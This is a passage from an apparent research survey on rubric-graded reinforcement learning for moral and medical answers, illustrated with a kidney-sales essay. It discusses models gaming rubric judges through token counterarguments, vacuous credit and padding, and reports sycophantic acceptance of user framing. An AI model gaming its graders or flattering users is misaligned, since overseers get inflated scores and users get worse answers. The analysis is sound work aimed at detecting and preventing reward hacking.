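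A short rubric can score the token essay higher even when the judge makes no mistakes. If the developer keeps only the first three criteria, the token essay gets 7/7 and the essay that answers the objection gets 5/7. The full rubric also has a gap, since none of its criteria covers a reply to objection B. If the second essay added "Some people also worry about unpaid donors" and said nothing more about it, it would score 14/14 despite containing a token counterargument.

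An essay's effect on the model depends on how its score compares with others. Mahmoud and colleagues train with *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), in which the model writes several responses to the same request, 16 in their case. Training makes the responses that score above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. For example, a group might contain the two essays above and a third that argues for legal sales without mentioning any objection, which gets 5/14 (3 for its position and 2 for dismissing nothing). With the careful judge, the average is 8/14, so the token essay falls just below it and becomes less likely. With the lax judge, the average is about 9.7/14, and the token essay is encouraged exactly as much as the essay that answers objection A. Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, replayed groups recorded during training on medical questions and found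 that removing one undeserved award could similarly reverse whether training encouraged or discouraged a response.

### Counting undeserved credit

Mahmoud and colleagues give the most detailed answer so far to how often judges make such mistakes. Their experiment with a weak judge was part of a set of four training runs on a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which paired a weak and a strong judge with both medical and science questions. They compared the judges with the majority verdict of a panel made up of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, which *MOREBENCH* also uses for moral reasoning, agreed on 92% in both fields.

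Every 25 training steps, the model answered the same 300 test questions in its field. The researchers picked out the new credits, meaning criteria that the training judge now passed but had failed at the previous check. They counted a new credit as wrong if all three panel models rejected it, and calculated the rate of wrong credits by dividing their weight by the weight of all new credits. For example, suppose a kidney essay gains 3 points for replying to objection A and 2 for mentioning objection B. If all three panel models find the mention but no reply, the rate is 3/5, or 60%.

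With the weak judge, this rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. The true rates are probably higher, because a credit counts as valid if even one panel member approves it. Two larger versions of the trained model, the biggest with 32 billion parameters, showed the same rise of about 25 percentage points in medicine with the weak judge, so making the model bigger did not prevent the increase.

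The 65% is the share of new credits that were false, not of the whole score. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) comes closer to measuring the false share of the whole score with its "overclaim fraction", the share of criteria that the training judge marks as satisfied and a stronger judge rejects. The rate for new credits may have risen partly because, once a model has learned to meet the criteria within its reach, any further credits are more likely to be undeserved.

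On HealthBench, a separate test with rubrics written by physicians, the model trained with the weak judge improved until step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain, while the model trained with the strong judge kept nearly all of its gain to the end. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained another small model on medicine and science with five different judges, and changing only the judge produced a substantial spread in scores.

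The model was capable of better results than it achieved under the weak judge. When Mahmoud and colleagues put the criteria in the untrained model's instructions, it scored 0.75 in medicine and 0.65 in science by the panel's verdicts. During training with the weak judge, it never scored above 0.38 and 0.36 when answering without the criteria. The researchers based a warning signal on this difference. They have the model write answers with the criteria in view, then measure how probable those answers are for the same model without the criteria. The difference shrinks as the model learns to write as if it could read the rubric. Under the weak judge, it stopped shrinking at about the point where the panel's scores peaked, though the training reward was still rising.

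### Six mistakes, applied to an objection

Mahmoud and colleagues collected all 53,447 wrong credits from the four runs. For each one, GPT-5.4 wrote a sentence describing what the judge had failed to enforce, and a smaller model sorted these sentences into six types. The first four columns of the table below show their results. The two smallest shares were calculated by subtraction. The last column applies each type to the kidney debate.

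| Type | Group | What the judge does | Share | An equivalent for objection A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing conjunct | Partial compound | Accepts one part of a two-part requirement | 32.9% | The criterion requires raising the worry and answering it; the essay only raises it |
| Incomplete enumeration | Partial compound | Accepts fewer items than required | 3.1% | The criterion requires two replies; the essay gives one |
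| Inferred content | Implicit as explicit | Supplies a claim that the response never makes | 17.9% | The essay says "regulated", and the judge infers protection for people in debt |
| Missing supporting element | Implicit as explicit | Accepts a claim without the required reason, contrast or qualification | 16.6% | The essay says that the pressure would be manageable and gives no reason |
| Concept substitution | Imprecise verification | Accepts a related idea as the required one | 8.3% | The essay explains how poor patients could get kidneys; the criterion is about poor sellers |
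| Topical alignment | Imprecise verification | Checks only that the response is on the right subject | 21.1% | The essay has a paragraph on poverty and health, with nothing about pressure to sell |

The most important error for token counterarguments is giving credit when a required supporting element is missing. A sentence like "Some worry that poor people would feel forced to sell, but this pressure would be manageable" is phrased as a reply and contradicts the objection, but gives no reason. In the medical and science data, the corresponding error was crediting a recommendation without the required explanation of why it was necessary.

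A judge that checks only for topical alignment would give credit to an even weaker essay, one that never addresses the objection. The essay could earn credit for covering poverty by describing the hardship of poor people in Iran or the link between debt and illness. The more a model writes about the general area of an objection, the more chances it has to earn this credit.

The judge had instructions to pass a criterion with several parts only if the response met every part, yet its most common error was passing responses that missed a part. The weak judge gave about seven times as many wrong credits as the strong one, but the six types of error appeared in nearly the same proportions under both. Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the errors reflect a basic limitation of checking responses against rubrics. Models sorted the errors into types, so the exact percentages are less reliable than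 the finding that no single type dominates.

Fan and Yoon tested for the same weakness using 1,000 responses that had earned credit during training on medical questions. They had GPT-5.5 delete everything that met a particular criterion but leave the general statements, and two judges scored the shortened responses. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit to 82.0% of the responses it had credited in full, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini to 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 instead deleted general statements and left the required content, the figures were 93.1% and 95.0%. GPT-4o-mini therefore withdrew credit only 11 percentage points more often when the required content was deleted than when general statements were. Some of the original awards may have been undeserved, in which case there was little required content to delete.

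Fan and Yoon call credit for missing content *vacuous credit* and find that judges give it for empty assurances, generic safety advice and "defensive qualifications". In their main example, a patient who has had a stent fitted asks how often to go for check-ups and whether this varies by region. The criterion requires asking where the patient lives, but the judge gives the point to a response that only says guidelines differ between regions. A moral essay that only says views on organ sales differ could earn credit for engaging with those views in much the same way.

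### A careful judge with an incomplete rubric

Better judges would fix only some of this, because a judge can apply a rubric correctly and still reward a worse response. Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers to 500 questions from the medical model trained with the strong judge with answers from the same model before training. The three panel models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the questions when they judged by the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they judged without it. Excluding ties, the panel preferred the trained model with the rubric and the untrained model without it on 304 of 432 questions.

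The judges without the rubric also rated the answers from 1 to 7 on separate qualities. After training, the model's rating for completeness rose from 4.56 to 5.63, but its ratings fell for factual correctness (4.85 to 4.00), relevance (5.91 to 4.82) and conciseness (5.71 to 2.80). Its overall rating fell from 4.91 to 3.89. During training, its answers grew from about 2,100 to about 5,800 characters.

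However, these judges had instructions to score qualities including conciseness and relevance, to pay special attention to factual correctness, and to rate a long answer with several errors below a short accurate one. This guidance is sensible for medicine, but it favours the qualities that the trained model had lost. A judge with no guidance might have liked the longer answers more.

To explain the conflict, Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 12,956 criteria by what each one checks. Presence-based criteria carried 90.2% of the weight. Absence-based criteria, which check that a response avoids errors or unwanted content, carried 8.6%, and the other 1.1% fit neither group.

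| What the criterion checks | Share of weight | Satisfied before training | Satisfied after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| States a specific fact | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| Lists several items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| Has a certain style or format | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| Contains a safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Mentions a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| *All presence-based* | 90.2% | 27.6% | 42.5% |
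| Keeps something out | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
| Contains no errors | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |
| *All absence-based* | 8.6% | 51.6% | 49.6% |

In the medical run, the largest gain was on safety disclaimers, such as advice to consult a healthcare provider, and the next largest was on topic mentions. Specific facts, which take more knowledge to get right, improved only about half as much as topic mentions. The sentence "Some critics worry about exploitation" is much like a safety disclaimer, because it would fit almost any essay on paying people for body parts and a writer can include it without knowing anything about kidneys. *Autorubric* (2026) found a related pattern in a short training run on following instructions, where style, phrasing and format improved most while some criteria about content and facts stayed unmet. Style improved little in the medical run, however, so it is hard to predict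 which easy features a model will pick up first.

The weights are lopsided for a good reason. An expert can list the facts a good answer should contain, but nobody can list every way an answer might mislead. Likewise, a rubric's author can write "mentions that poverty could put pressure on sellers" in a few seconds. To penalise bad replies, she would have to foresee every kind a model might produce, such as labelling the objection, repeating the thesis, or answering a different objection.

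The formula allows negative weights, but that made no difference in this study because every weight in the training data was positive. The absence-based criteria in that data describe good behavior, such as not making up eligibility rules.

The link between presence-based criteria and worse answers is a correlation. For a given question, answers that satisfied more presence-based criteria tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53) and to contain more false claims (0.20). The *proportion* of false claims barely changed (−0.01), which suggests that the model made more errors mostly because it made more claims. Each of the four training runs was done only once, so chance differences between runs could account for some of the results. Mahmoud and colleagues say the natural next step is to change the weights deliberately. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) did something similar for judges in *Reproducing,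 Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planting known biases in a judge and observing the trained model exploit them. Their work supports a causal role for bad judges but doesn't test one for incomplete rubrics.

The judges' preference for the untrained model also may not carry over to ethics. False facts in a long medical answer can do harm, but judges without a rubric may be less bothered by a long moral essay that leaves many objections unanswered.

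### Mentioning and explaining in a moral rubric

In moral dilemmas, whether a rubric rewards mentioning a consideration or answering it can affect a response's score. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, reanalysed *MOREBENCH* by having models write their own rubrics for its dilemmas. They then paired model-written and human-written criteria that made nearly the same point and scored the same response on both. In one dilemma, a research leader must decide whether to retract a paper that nobody can reproduce, although its first author objects. The model-written criterion requires the response to acknowledge the legal risks of retracting, such as a defamation suit. The human-written criterion requires it to consider those risks and explain "how they affect the reasoning". The same response passed the first and failed the second.

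The legal risk is an objection to retracting the paper, and this response treated it roughly like a token counterargument. The pattern is general but modest. Across 5,181 matched pairs, responses met the model-written criteria 89.4% of the time and the human-written criteria 81.4% of the time.

Zhu and Lazar draw the opposite lesson from such cases. They think many human criteria are unfair because they combine two demands or require a particular line of argument that a good response could reasonably leave out. For example, one criterion requires the response to say that refusing medication leaves the user's therapist with an unclear path forward. When the researchers had a model rewrite the 44% of human criteria that failed *MOREBENCH*'s own standard of generality, the average score rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

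Zhu and Lazar are right about the therapist, but the rewritten rubric also separates models less well. Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, rose to 89.0, about a point behind Claude Opus 4.6 at 90.2. Zhu and Lazar take this as evidence that even small models can organise moral considerations. It could equally mean that the general criteria are easy to satisfy, and a rubric that nearly every response satisfies provides very little training signal. They accept that the current rubric method cannot test whether a recommendation is consistent with the reasoning behind it.

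Their complaint about double demands points to a real difficulty in rewarding replies. A reply needs an objection to answer, so a criterion about replies naturally has two parts, mentioning the objection and answering it. If the developer follows the usual advice and splits the criterion, the mention earns points by itself, as it does in the kidney rubric. If she keeps the parts together, a judge that overlooks the second part will give full points for a mention alone.

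Who writes the rubric also matters, since developers increasingly generate training rubrics automatically. Zhu and Lazar compared the criteria found only in models' rubrics with those found only in human ones. Balanced framing of the dilemma made up about 10% of the model-only criteria (597) and 4% of the human-only criteria (103). An essay with performative balance could easily satisfy a criterion like that. But the models' rubrics also contained far more criteria about connecting the reasoning to the conclusion (816 against 102), which such an essay should fail. Whether a model-written rubric encourages or discourages performative balance would depend on how the criteria are weighted and how strictly the judge checks that connection.

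Negative criteria, which could penalise a groundless dismissal, are also rare in *MOREBENCH*. They make up 8.65% of its criteria, or just under 10% when each criterion is weighted by its size, from 1 to 3. So a rubric that experts in moral philosophy wrote by hand has roughly the same balance of positive and negative criteria as the medical ones, though the comparison is loose because a positive criterion can also require a response to avoid something.

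### Training on *MOREBENCH*

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Alignment Really Need Diversity?*, used the *MOREBENCH* criteria as a training reward. They wanted to know whether moral questions, which allow several defensible answers, need training methods that preserve variety. Using GPT-5 as the judge would have cost too much, so they trained a very small model, Qwen3-1.7B, to imitate its verdicts. The small judge agreed with GPT-5 on 87% of verdicts for the main dilemmas and on 69% for dilemmas that require reasoning within a given moral theory.

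Their reward formula gives negative criteria much more influence than the one at the start of this section. It takes the share of positive weight that a response earns and subtracts the share of negative weight that it triggers. In the kidney example, the token essay earns 7 of the 12 positive points but triggers the only negative criterion, so a careful judge would give it 7/12 − 2/2, or about −0.42. The essay that ignores both objections gets 3/12, or 0.25. Under the formula from Mahmoud and colleagues, the token essay beats it by 7/14 to 5/14. The choice of formula can therefore decide whether raising objections and dismissing them scores higher than ignoring them. But even with the subtraction, an essay that mentions the objections without dismissing them would get 7/12, or 0.58, and a lax judge would still give the token essay 0.83, the same as the essay that answers objection A.

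The most effective of the five training methods raised one model's score from 0.37 to 0.67 on the main dilemmas and from 0.45 to 0.76 on the theory dilemmas. Another model's score rose from 0.44 to 0.69 on the main dilemmas and from 0.49 to 0.74 on the theory dilemmas. The gains were almost identical on the two sets, although the judge was much less reliable on the theory dilemmas. GPT-5 might not have given credit for some of the improvement there, and Zhang and colleagues don't report separate scores from a stronger panel that would settle the question.

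They also found that the highest-scoring responses to a moral dilemma resembled one another more than the highest-scoring solutions to a mathematics problem did. In their case study, a brand offers a fashion blogger career opportunities in return for a positive review of a dress that turns out to be poor. Six responses, two from each of three training methods, all analyse the situation, list the pros and cons of a flattering review and an honest one, and recommend writing an honest but constructive review and speaking privately to the brand. Zhang and colleagues describe this as "apparent multi-perspective consideration without substantive diversity".

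All six responses commit to a recommendation, so they don't show performative balance. Speaking privately to the brand also partly answers the worry about the blogger's career. The harder question is what she should do if the brand drops her anyway, and the paper condenses the responses too heavily to show whether any of them addresses this. The case study covers a single dilemma and includes no response from before the training. The models may already have favored this plan before then, since Kim and colleagues found that commercial models also converge on the same arguments in opinion essays.

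## A training experiment in which models hedged less

A developer can also reward a model for the overall quality of its arguments, instead of using raters' impressions or a checklist. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried this with moral dilemmas, assuming that a model that argues well is more likely to judge well. The trained model gave firmer verdicts and more direct advice, but its moral judgement did not improve.

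### Dilemmas without a compromise

The dilemmas come from four novels: *Les Misérables*, *Pride and Prejudice*, *Moby-Dick* and *Crime and Punishment*. A larger model extracted 185 of them and wrote each one's situation and two competing duties as logical statements. In the example it was given, a man can steal bread for a starving child or obey the law against theft. A logic solver then checked that a person in each situation could fulfil either duty but not both. This removed dilemmas with an easy compromise, which the model being trained might have learned to exploit, and left 156.

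The researchers paired each dilemma with each of five ethical frameworks (Kant's ethics, utilitarianism, virtue ethics, care ethics and social contract theory), which made 780 prompts. In each prompt, they told the model to act as a scholar of the assigned framework, resolve the dilemma "strictly" through that framework and give a clear recommendation.

The model, a small one called Gemma-4 4B, wrote eight answers to each prompt and then acted as the judge of its own answers. It compared all 28 possible pairs twice, with the order reversed the second time. If its preference changed with the order, the pair counted as a tie. The researchers converted the results into a strength, s, for each answer, using a formula for the probability that answer i beats answer j:

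> e^(s_i) ÷ (e^(s_i) + ν × e^(s_j))

The number ν is greater than 1 and allows for ties. If ν were 1.5, two equally strong answers would each win 40% of the time and tie the other 20%.

A length penalty then lowers the reward of longer answers. An answer one standard deviation longer than its group's average loses 0.3 from its strength. As in GRPO, training favours the answers that do better than the rest of their group.

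The main run went through the dilemmas twice and applied the reward only to the visible answers. In a second run the researchers also applied it to the reasoning before the answers, and in a third they replaced the novels' dilemmas with ones a model had invented.

### What "dialectic" means to the judge

The judge's instructions follow the taxonomy of argument quality in *Computational Argumentation Quality Assessment in Natural Language* (Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues, 2017). *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025) calls it the most commonly adopted one. Its fifteen dimensions are overall quality and fourteen others, grouped under logic (whether the premises support the conclusion), rhetoric (whether the text persuades its audience) and dialectic (whether it helps to resolve a disagreement reasonably).

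Dialectic has one general dimension, reasonableness, and three narrower ones. *Global acceptability* is whether the audience would accept the arguments and the way they are framed. *Global relevance* is whether the text helps resolve the issue. *Global sufficiency* is whether the text rebuts the counterarguments the writer could anticipate.

Global sufficiency is the closest of the fifteen to Johnson's dialectical tier, and it raises the same problem. Wachsmuth and colleagues note that the number of possible objections could be infinite, so they follow the logician T. Edward Damer in requiring replies only to those the writer can anticipate. Later papers describe global sufficiency differently. *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as rebuttal of counterarguments, while *Intrinsic Quality Assessment of Arguments* (2020) describes it as "discussing both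 sides". An essay with performative balance would meet only the second description.

The tournament judge used the stricter wording. It reasoned through all fifteen dimensions and then gave four verdicts, on logic, rhetoric, dialectic and overall quality. Only the overall verdict counted towards the reward, so a reply to an objection could earn credit directly through just one of the fifteen dimensions.

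### How the language changed

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues measured 101 features of the answers and compared the model's second pass through the dilemmas with its first. The figures therefore show change during training, not the full difference from the original model. Fifty-eight features moved in the same direction in all three runs.

Use of "must" and "should" rose by 1.01 standard deviations, or by 0.26 after adjusting for the answers' greater length. The reward favoured these words more than any other feature. Words that introduce a concession became rarer under every framework. "Though" and "although" fell by 11–39%, and "even if" and "no matter" by 30–50%. "Because" also became rarer, while "not" became more common.

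One pair of extracts discusses state execution from Kant's point of view. In the first pass, the model explained that human beings have unconditional worth because they can act on a moral law they give themselves. In the second, it wrote that we must "move beyond sentimentality or utilitarian calculus", and mentioned in brackets the possible benefit of terrifying the population. In that sentence alone, the model dismisses the deterrence argument with a label and gives no reason. But the prompt had told it to argue strictly as a Kantian, and the rest of the answer may have given a reason.

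The words "can", "may" and "might" became more common too, except under Kantian prompts. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues take this as a sign that the model prescribed more without becoming dogmatic. Henselmans and colleagues counted such words as marks of uncertainty, so by their measure the model hedged slightly more. But "can" often describes ability, so counting these words is only a rough measure of doubt.

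### Better dialectic with fewer concessions

The researchers recorded the judge's separate verdicts on logic, rhetoric and dialectic for 144 groups of answers. The ranking by overall reward had an average correlation of 0.94 with the ranking by dialectic, where 1 would be an identical order, compared with 0.68 for logic and 0.53 for rhetoric. It seems odd that a reward so close to dialectic made concessions rarer, since dialectic includes answering objections.

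Part of the explanation may be that answering objections is only a minor part of dialectic. A firm recommendation helps resolve the issue and can seem reasonable and acceptable without addressing any objections. A judge could therefore prefer the more decisive answer on dialectic while paying little attention to rebuttal.

The correlation may also exaggerate how much dialectic mattered. One model gave both verdicts in the same response, judging dialectic immediately before overall quality. If it had already chosen a favourite answer, it would probably have named it both times, so the correlation doesn't show that the first verdict caused the second.

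Words like "though" are also no better a guide than "however" to whether a writer has answered an objection. Consider three sentences about kidney sales:

- "Though poor sellers would face pressure, the law should allow sales."
- "Poor sellers would face pressure from creditors, so the law must put the payment out of creditors' reach."
- "The duty to save lives is binding, and the law must therefore allow sales."

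The first sentence contains a concessive word and a token counterargument. The second answers the objection without a concessive word, and the third does not address the objection. Training that replaced the first sentence with either of the others would produce the same fall in "though" and the same rise in "must". De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues describe the trained model as deriving binding verdicts "instead of weighing competing duties against concessions", but their word counts are not enough to support that description.

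The 101 features included "rebuttal indicators", but the paper reports no result for them. No human rated the answers or read them to see whether they dealt with objections. The dilemmas would suit such a check well, because each has a duty that the recommendation overrides, and a reader could look at how the answer handles that duty.

The tests of the judge don't settle the question either. On 15,000 pairs of arguments written by people, the small model preferred the same argument in both orders about two thirds of the time, and in 78.5% of those cases it agreed with the crowd. Where the crowd's preference was weak, the model agreed with it little more often than chance. The crowd rated overall quality, so agreement with its ratings doesn't show whether the dialectic verdict reflects rebuttal. The larger model agreed with three experts on every dimension about as well as they agreed with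 one another, but it never judged answers during training. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Argument Quality Annotators?* (2024) tested older models and found that their agreement with human raters was especially unstable on local and global sufficiency.

Ivanova and Gubelmann (2025), in *The Shift from Logic to Dialectic in Argumentation Theory*, raise the more basic objection that nobody can assess an isolated argument dialectically, because its value depends on whom it addresses and how it engages the other side. This applies only partly here, since every dilemma contains an opposing duty. But the judge had no particular objector in mind, and nobody challenged the model when it ignored that duty.

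### Firmer verdicts on new questions

The researchers then tested the original and the trained model on three sets of questions that had played no part in training.

| Test | What the figure measures | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoralChoice, ambiguous dilemmas | Verdict changes when the two options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| *ELEPHANT*, advice posts | Advice is indirect | 25.5% | 6.2% |
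| *ELEPHANT*, advice posts | Reply accepts the user's framing | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| *ELEPHANT*, advice posts | Model sides with the narrator in both versions of a conflict | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| MORABLES, fables | Model picks the right moral out of five | 56.5% | 53.4% |

*ELEPHANT* (2025) measures how far models protect a user's self-image when giving advice. In the 1,391 posts used here, people describe everyday situations. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) explains that advice is *indirect* if it softens criticism or guidance. A reply *accepts the framing* if it doesn't challenge the way the user describes the situation. The test for *moral sycophancy* presents the same conflict from each side. In one post, a daughter is annoyed that her mother went out for drinks without making dinner. A model contradicts itself if it tells both the daughter and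 the mother that they did nothing wrong.

The trained model recognised the dilemmas' ambiguity slightly more often than before (19.1% against 16.0%), so it did not become firmer by overlooking their difficulty. It also stopped softening most of its advice. The larger model's scores for the same replies confirmed that indirect advice fell from 11.2% to 0.6%.

After training, the models accepted the user's framing more often, which was the wrong direction. The larger model's judgments also showed a rise, but they put the rate above half both before and after training, so the direction of the change is more reliable than the rates themselves. The fable scores and the rate of moral sycophancy are measured without a judge model. The fable score fell by 3.1 points, more than chance variation between items would explain.

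De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for reaching verdicts learns to base them on the easiest premise to use, the one in the prompt. They haven't tested this, but the training dilemmas would encourage it, because their facts are given and the model gains nothing by disputing them. If a user asked, "Since nobody has to sell a kidney, is there any reason to ban sales?", the model might answer with a firm no. Objection A challenges the user's premise, so a model that accepts the premise wouldn't raise it.

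### What could explain the change

Changing the reward made hedging less common, but the experiment doesn't show where the habit came from. The original model had already been through its developer's usual training, and there is no earlier version to compare it with. *ELEPHANT* reports that the preference data developers use implicitly reward sycophantic behaviour, which is consistent with hedging coming from preference training but doesn't establish it. Hedging also fell without a change in reward. When the researchers put four well-chosen examples in the original model's prompt, its verdicts changed with the order of the options in only 2.1% of ambiguous dilemmas, and its advice was indirect in 0.1% of replies. Its moral sycophancy fell to 26.8%, lower than the trained model's, but it accepted the user's framing in 29.0% of replies.

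Four features of the tournament might explain why it pushed towards decisiveness:

- The framework came with the prompt. The model never had to weigh one moral theory against another, and it was working on dilemmas without a compromise under instructions to give a clear recommendation.
- The judge compared answers in pairs and had instructions to pick a winner if it saw any meaningful difference. When a grader scores answers one at a time, a careful survey and a firm verdict can both get a middling mark. In a direct comparison one of them usually has to lose.
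- The model judged itself. It may have favoured answers that resembled what it would write anyway. The older *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) found that wording that expresses certainty or doubt sways judge models' choices, though in one of its tests they preferred neutral wording to emphatic wording.
- Longer answers paid a penalty. Without it, the judge favoured length, and caveats take up space.

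The length penalty is a weaker explanation than it looks, because the answers grew from about 780 to 1,078 words despite it. The penalty compares each answer only with the other seven in its group, so if all eight grow by 100 words, none is penalized for the increase.

No run removed any of these four features, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered. Training on invented dilemmas produced most of the same shift in language at nearly full strength, so the nineteenth-century prose probably didn't cause it. Applying the reward to the reasoning weakened the shift but did not reverse it.

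The researchers trained one small model, did each run once, and worked only in English. Training made the model's own moral verdicts more consistent, but it made the model's comparisons of other people's arguments less consistent. When the researchers reversed the order of two human-written arguments, the model's preference changed in 29.9% of pairs before training and 38.5% afterwards.

### Other training on moral argument

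An and Du (2025), in *MoralReason*, explicitly penalised indecision when they trained Qwen3-4B, a model of similar size, to follow one moral framework at a time on ambiguous two-option dilemmas from MoralChoice. Claude Sonnet 4 had labelled which option each framework supports. The model earned 3 points for choosing that option, lost 1 for choosing the other, and lost 3 if its decision was unclear. It also earned 0.3 points for each word it used from a list associated with the framework, up to 2 points.

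A response that includes all the keywords earns 5 points if it picks the labelled option, 1 if it picks the other option and −1 if it makes no clear decision. Performative balance that avoids a decision therefore scores lower than a wrong answer. But the reward gives no credit for answering a counterargument. If the label said that a utilitarian should allow kidney sales, an essay that reached that conclusion with all the keywords would get full marks even if it never mentioned poor sellers.

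An and Du tested the model on 50 dilemmas it had not seen. They scored how strongly it leaned toward each of three frameworks, with the three scores adding up to 1. Training for utilitarianism raised that framework's score from 0.207 to 0.964, and training for duty-based ethics raised its score from 0.207 to 0.657. Training for virtue ethics did not improve its starting score of 0.586. These are the best scores reached at any point during training, so they somewhat overstate the results, and the duty-based score declined after its peak. The scores show that a model can learn to make the choices labeled as fitting a framework, but they don't measure the quality of its arguments.

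*Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?* (2026) rewards models for moral reasoning in a repeated game of cooperation and betrayal. The reward is based on a judge model's score from 0 to 4, which nobody has validated against human moral judgements.

Zhang and colleagues' *MOREBENCH* reward put less pressure on the model to commit than An and Du's did, because an undecided response could still earn much of its score by identifying considerations. On the main dilemmas, their best method scored 0.67 with one model, and the only method they tried for preserving variety among good answers scored 0.60 with the same model. Of these four rewards, only theirs could give separate points for answering a particular objection, and only if the expert who wrote the rubric had asked for such an answer.

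## Changing the reward so that replies count

A developer who wants models to answer objections can change how a rubric's points add up, change the rubric itself, have an opponent argue against the essay, question the model about what it wrote, or deduct points for bad replies. Researchers have tried versions of most of these methods, but mainly in medicine, science and mathematics.

### Criteria that earn points only together

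When a judge scores criteria separately, a model can make up for failing one by meeting others. In the kidney rubric, replying to objection A earns 3 points, while mentioning both objections earns 4. Replying takes more thought than a one-clause mention and is more likely to fail, so the model will probably learn to mention objections before it learns to answer them.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) proposes grouping related criteria, so that a response earns a group's points only if it meets every criterion in the group:

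> Reward = sum of (group weight × product of the group's verdicts) ÷ sum of all group weights

Each verdict is 1 or 0, so a group scores 0 if any of its verdicts is 0. A group's weight is the sum of its criteria's weights, ignoring minus signs. Suppose the mention of objection A (2 points), the reply (3) and the consequence for the conclusion (2) form one group worth 7 points, and the other criteria are unchanged. The table gives each essay's points out of 14.

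| Essay | Separate criteria, careful judge | Separate criteria, lax judge | Grouped, careful judge | Grouped, lax judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token essay | 7 | 12 | 5 | 7 |
| Essay that answers A and omits B | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Essay that ignores both objections | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The lax judge still credits the token essay with a reply it doesn't contain, but finds that this reply doesn't affect the conclusion, so the essay loses all 7 points. It now scores below the three essays' average of 8, and training would make the model less likely to write it.

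Grouping also changes how much reward a model gains by improving one habit at a time. Suppose a model replies to objection A in one essay out of ten, and draws the consequence in one out of ten, independently. If it becomes 10 percentage points more likely to mention the objection, separate scoring raises its expected reward by 0.1 × 2/14, or about 0.014. Grouped scoring raises it by 0.1 × 7/14 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.0005. Under grouped scoring, mentioning the objection more often therefore adds little reward until the replies improve. But a model that almost never does all three things gets almost no signal about how to start.

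The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical questions with rubrics of 20 to 30 criteria, which another model had sorted into two to five groups before training. They measured *coverage*, the score on detailed criteria for each question, and *appropriateness*, the score on criteria that doctors had agreed on and that were not used in training. One such criterion is whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored the answers on both.

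| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Separate criteria, summed | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| The same, with half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| The same criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| The same criteria, one overall score for the whole list | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Groups rewritten as descriptions, with conditions for failure | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, while shortening the answers recovered almost none. A version that gave partial credit within groups scored 36.3, so the all-or-nothing rule may not be essential. In the better rewards, no criterion earns points by itself.

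None of the methods restored appropriateness to its starting level. The group scores are still added together, so extra material still raises the reward, and the best method's answers ran to 9,800 characters, compared with 3,000 for the untrained model. An essay on kidney sales that fails the item on objection A could likewise gain points elsewhere, since the regrouped rubric still gives it 2 points for mentioning objection B and then ignoring it.

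The judge can also be fooled about a group. In this experiment it read a whole group and gave one verdict, although the formula multiplies separate verdicts. The judge therefore had to enforce several requirements at once, the task on which Mahmoud and colleagues' judges most often made mistakes. A developer could collect a verdict on each part and multiply them, but the experiment didn't include this.

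The researchers also trained models on science, writing and general conversation, but not on ethical argument. Separate scoring lowered appropriateness in science and conversation but raised it by 16 points in writing, so it might not harm a moral essay as it does a medical answer. The effect probably depends largely on the criteria. In medicine, naming an item without analysing it earned about a third as much as adding substance, and in writing it earned nothing measurable. A moral rubric full of "mentions" items is more like the medical rubrics than the writing ones.

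### Rubrics that change before or during training

A model trained on a fixed rubric can practise the same shortcuts at every step. *Rubric Dropout* removes a random 30 to 50% of the criteria at each training step, always leaving at least three. All responses to the same request are scored on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable. Evaluation uses the full rubric.

The researchers trained three sizes of Qwen3 on medicine and science with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 score the models on other tests. For the 8-billion-parameter model, dropping half the criteria raised the late-training score from 50.4 to 57.4 in science and from 28.2 to 30.1 in medicine. The models' best scores were nearly the same with and without dropping criteria, so the method mostly slowed the later decline. Dropping 60% gave slightly worse results than dropping none. In science,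 the gains were largest on criteria about comparisons, limitations and impact, which take more work than giving an example.

Repeated criteria weaken the method. If a rubric states one requirement in three ways, dropping half the criteria at random removes all three versions only about one time in eight. *Block Dropout* therefore groups similarly worded criteria into blocks and drops each block as a unit. It scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout, but the researchers ran most settings once. In the one setting they ran twice, Block Dropout scored lower in the first comparison (25.1 against 26.2) and higher in the second (25.9 against 23.1). The published gain of 2.8 points comes from the second.

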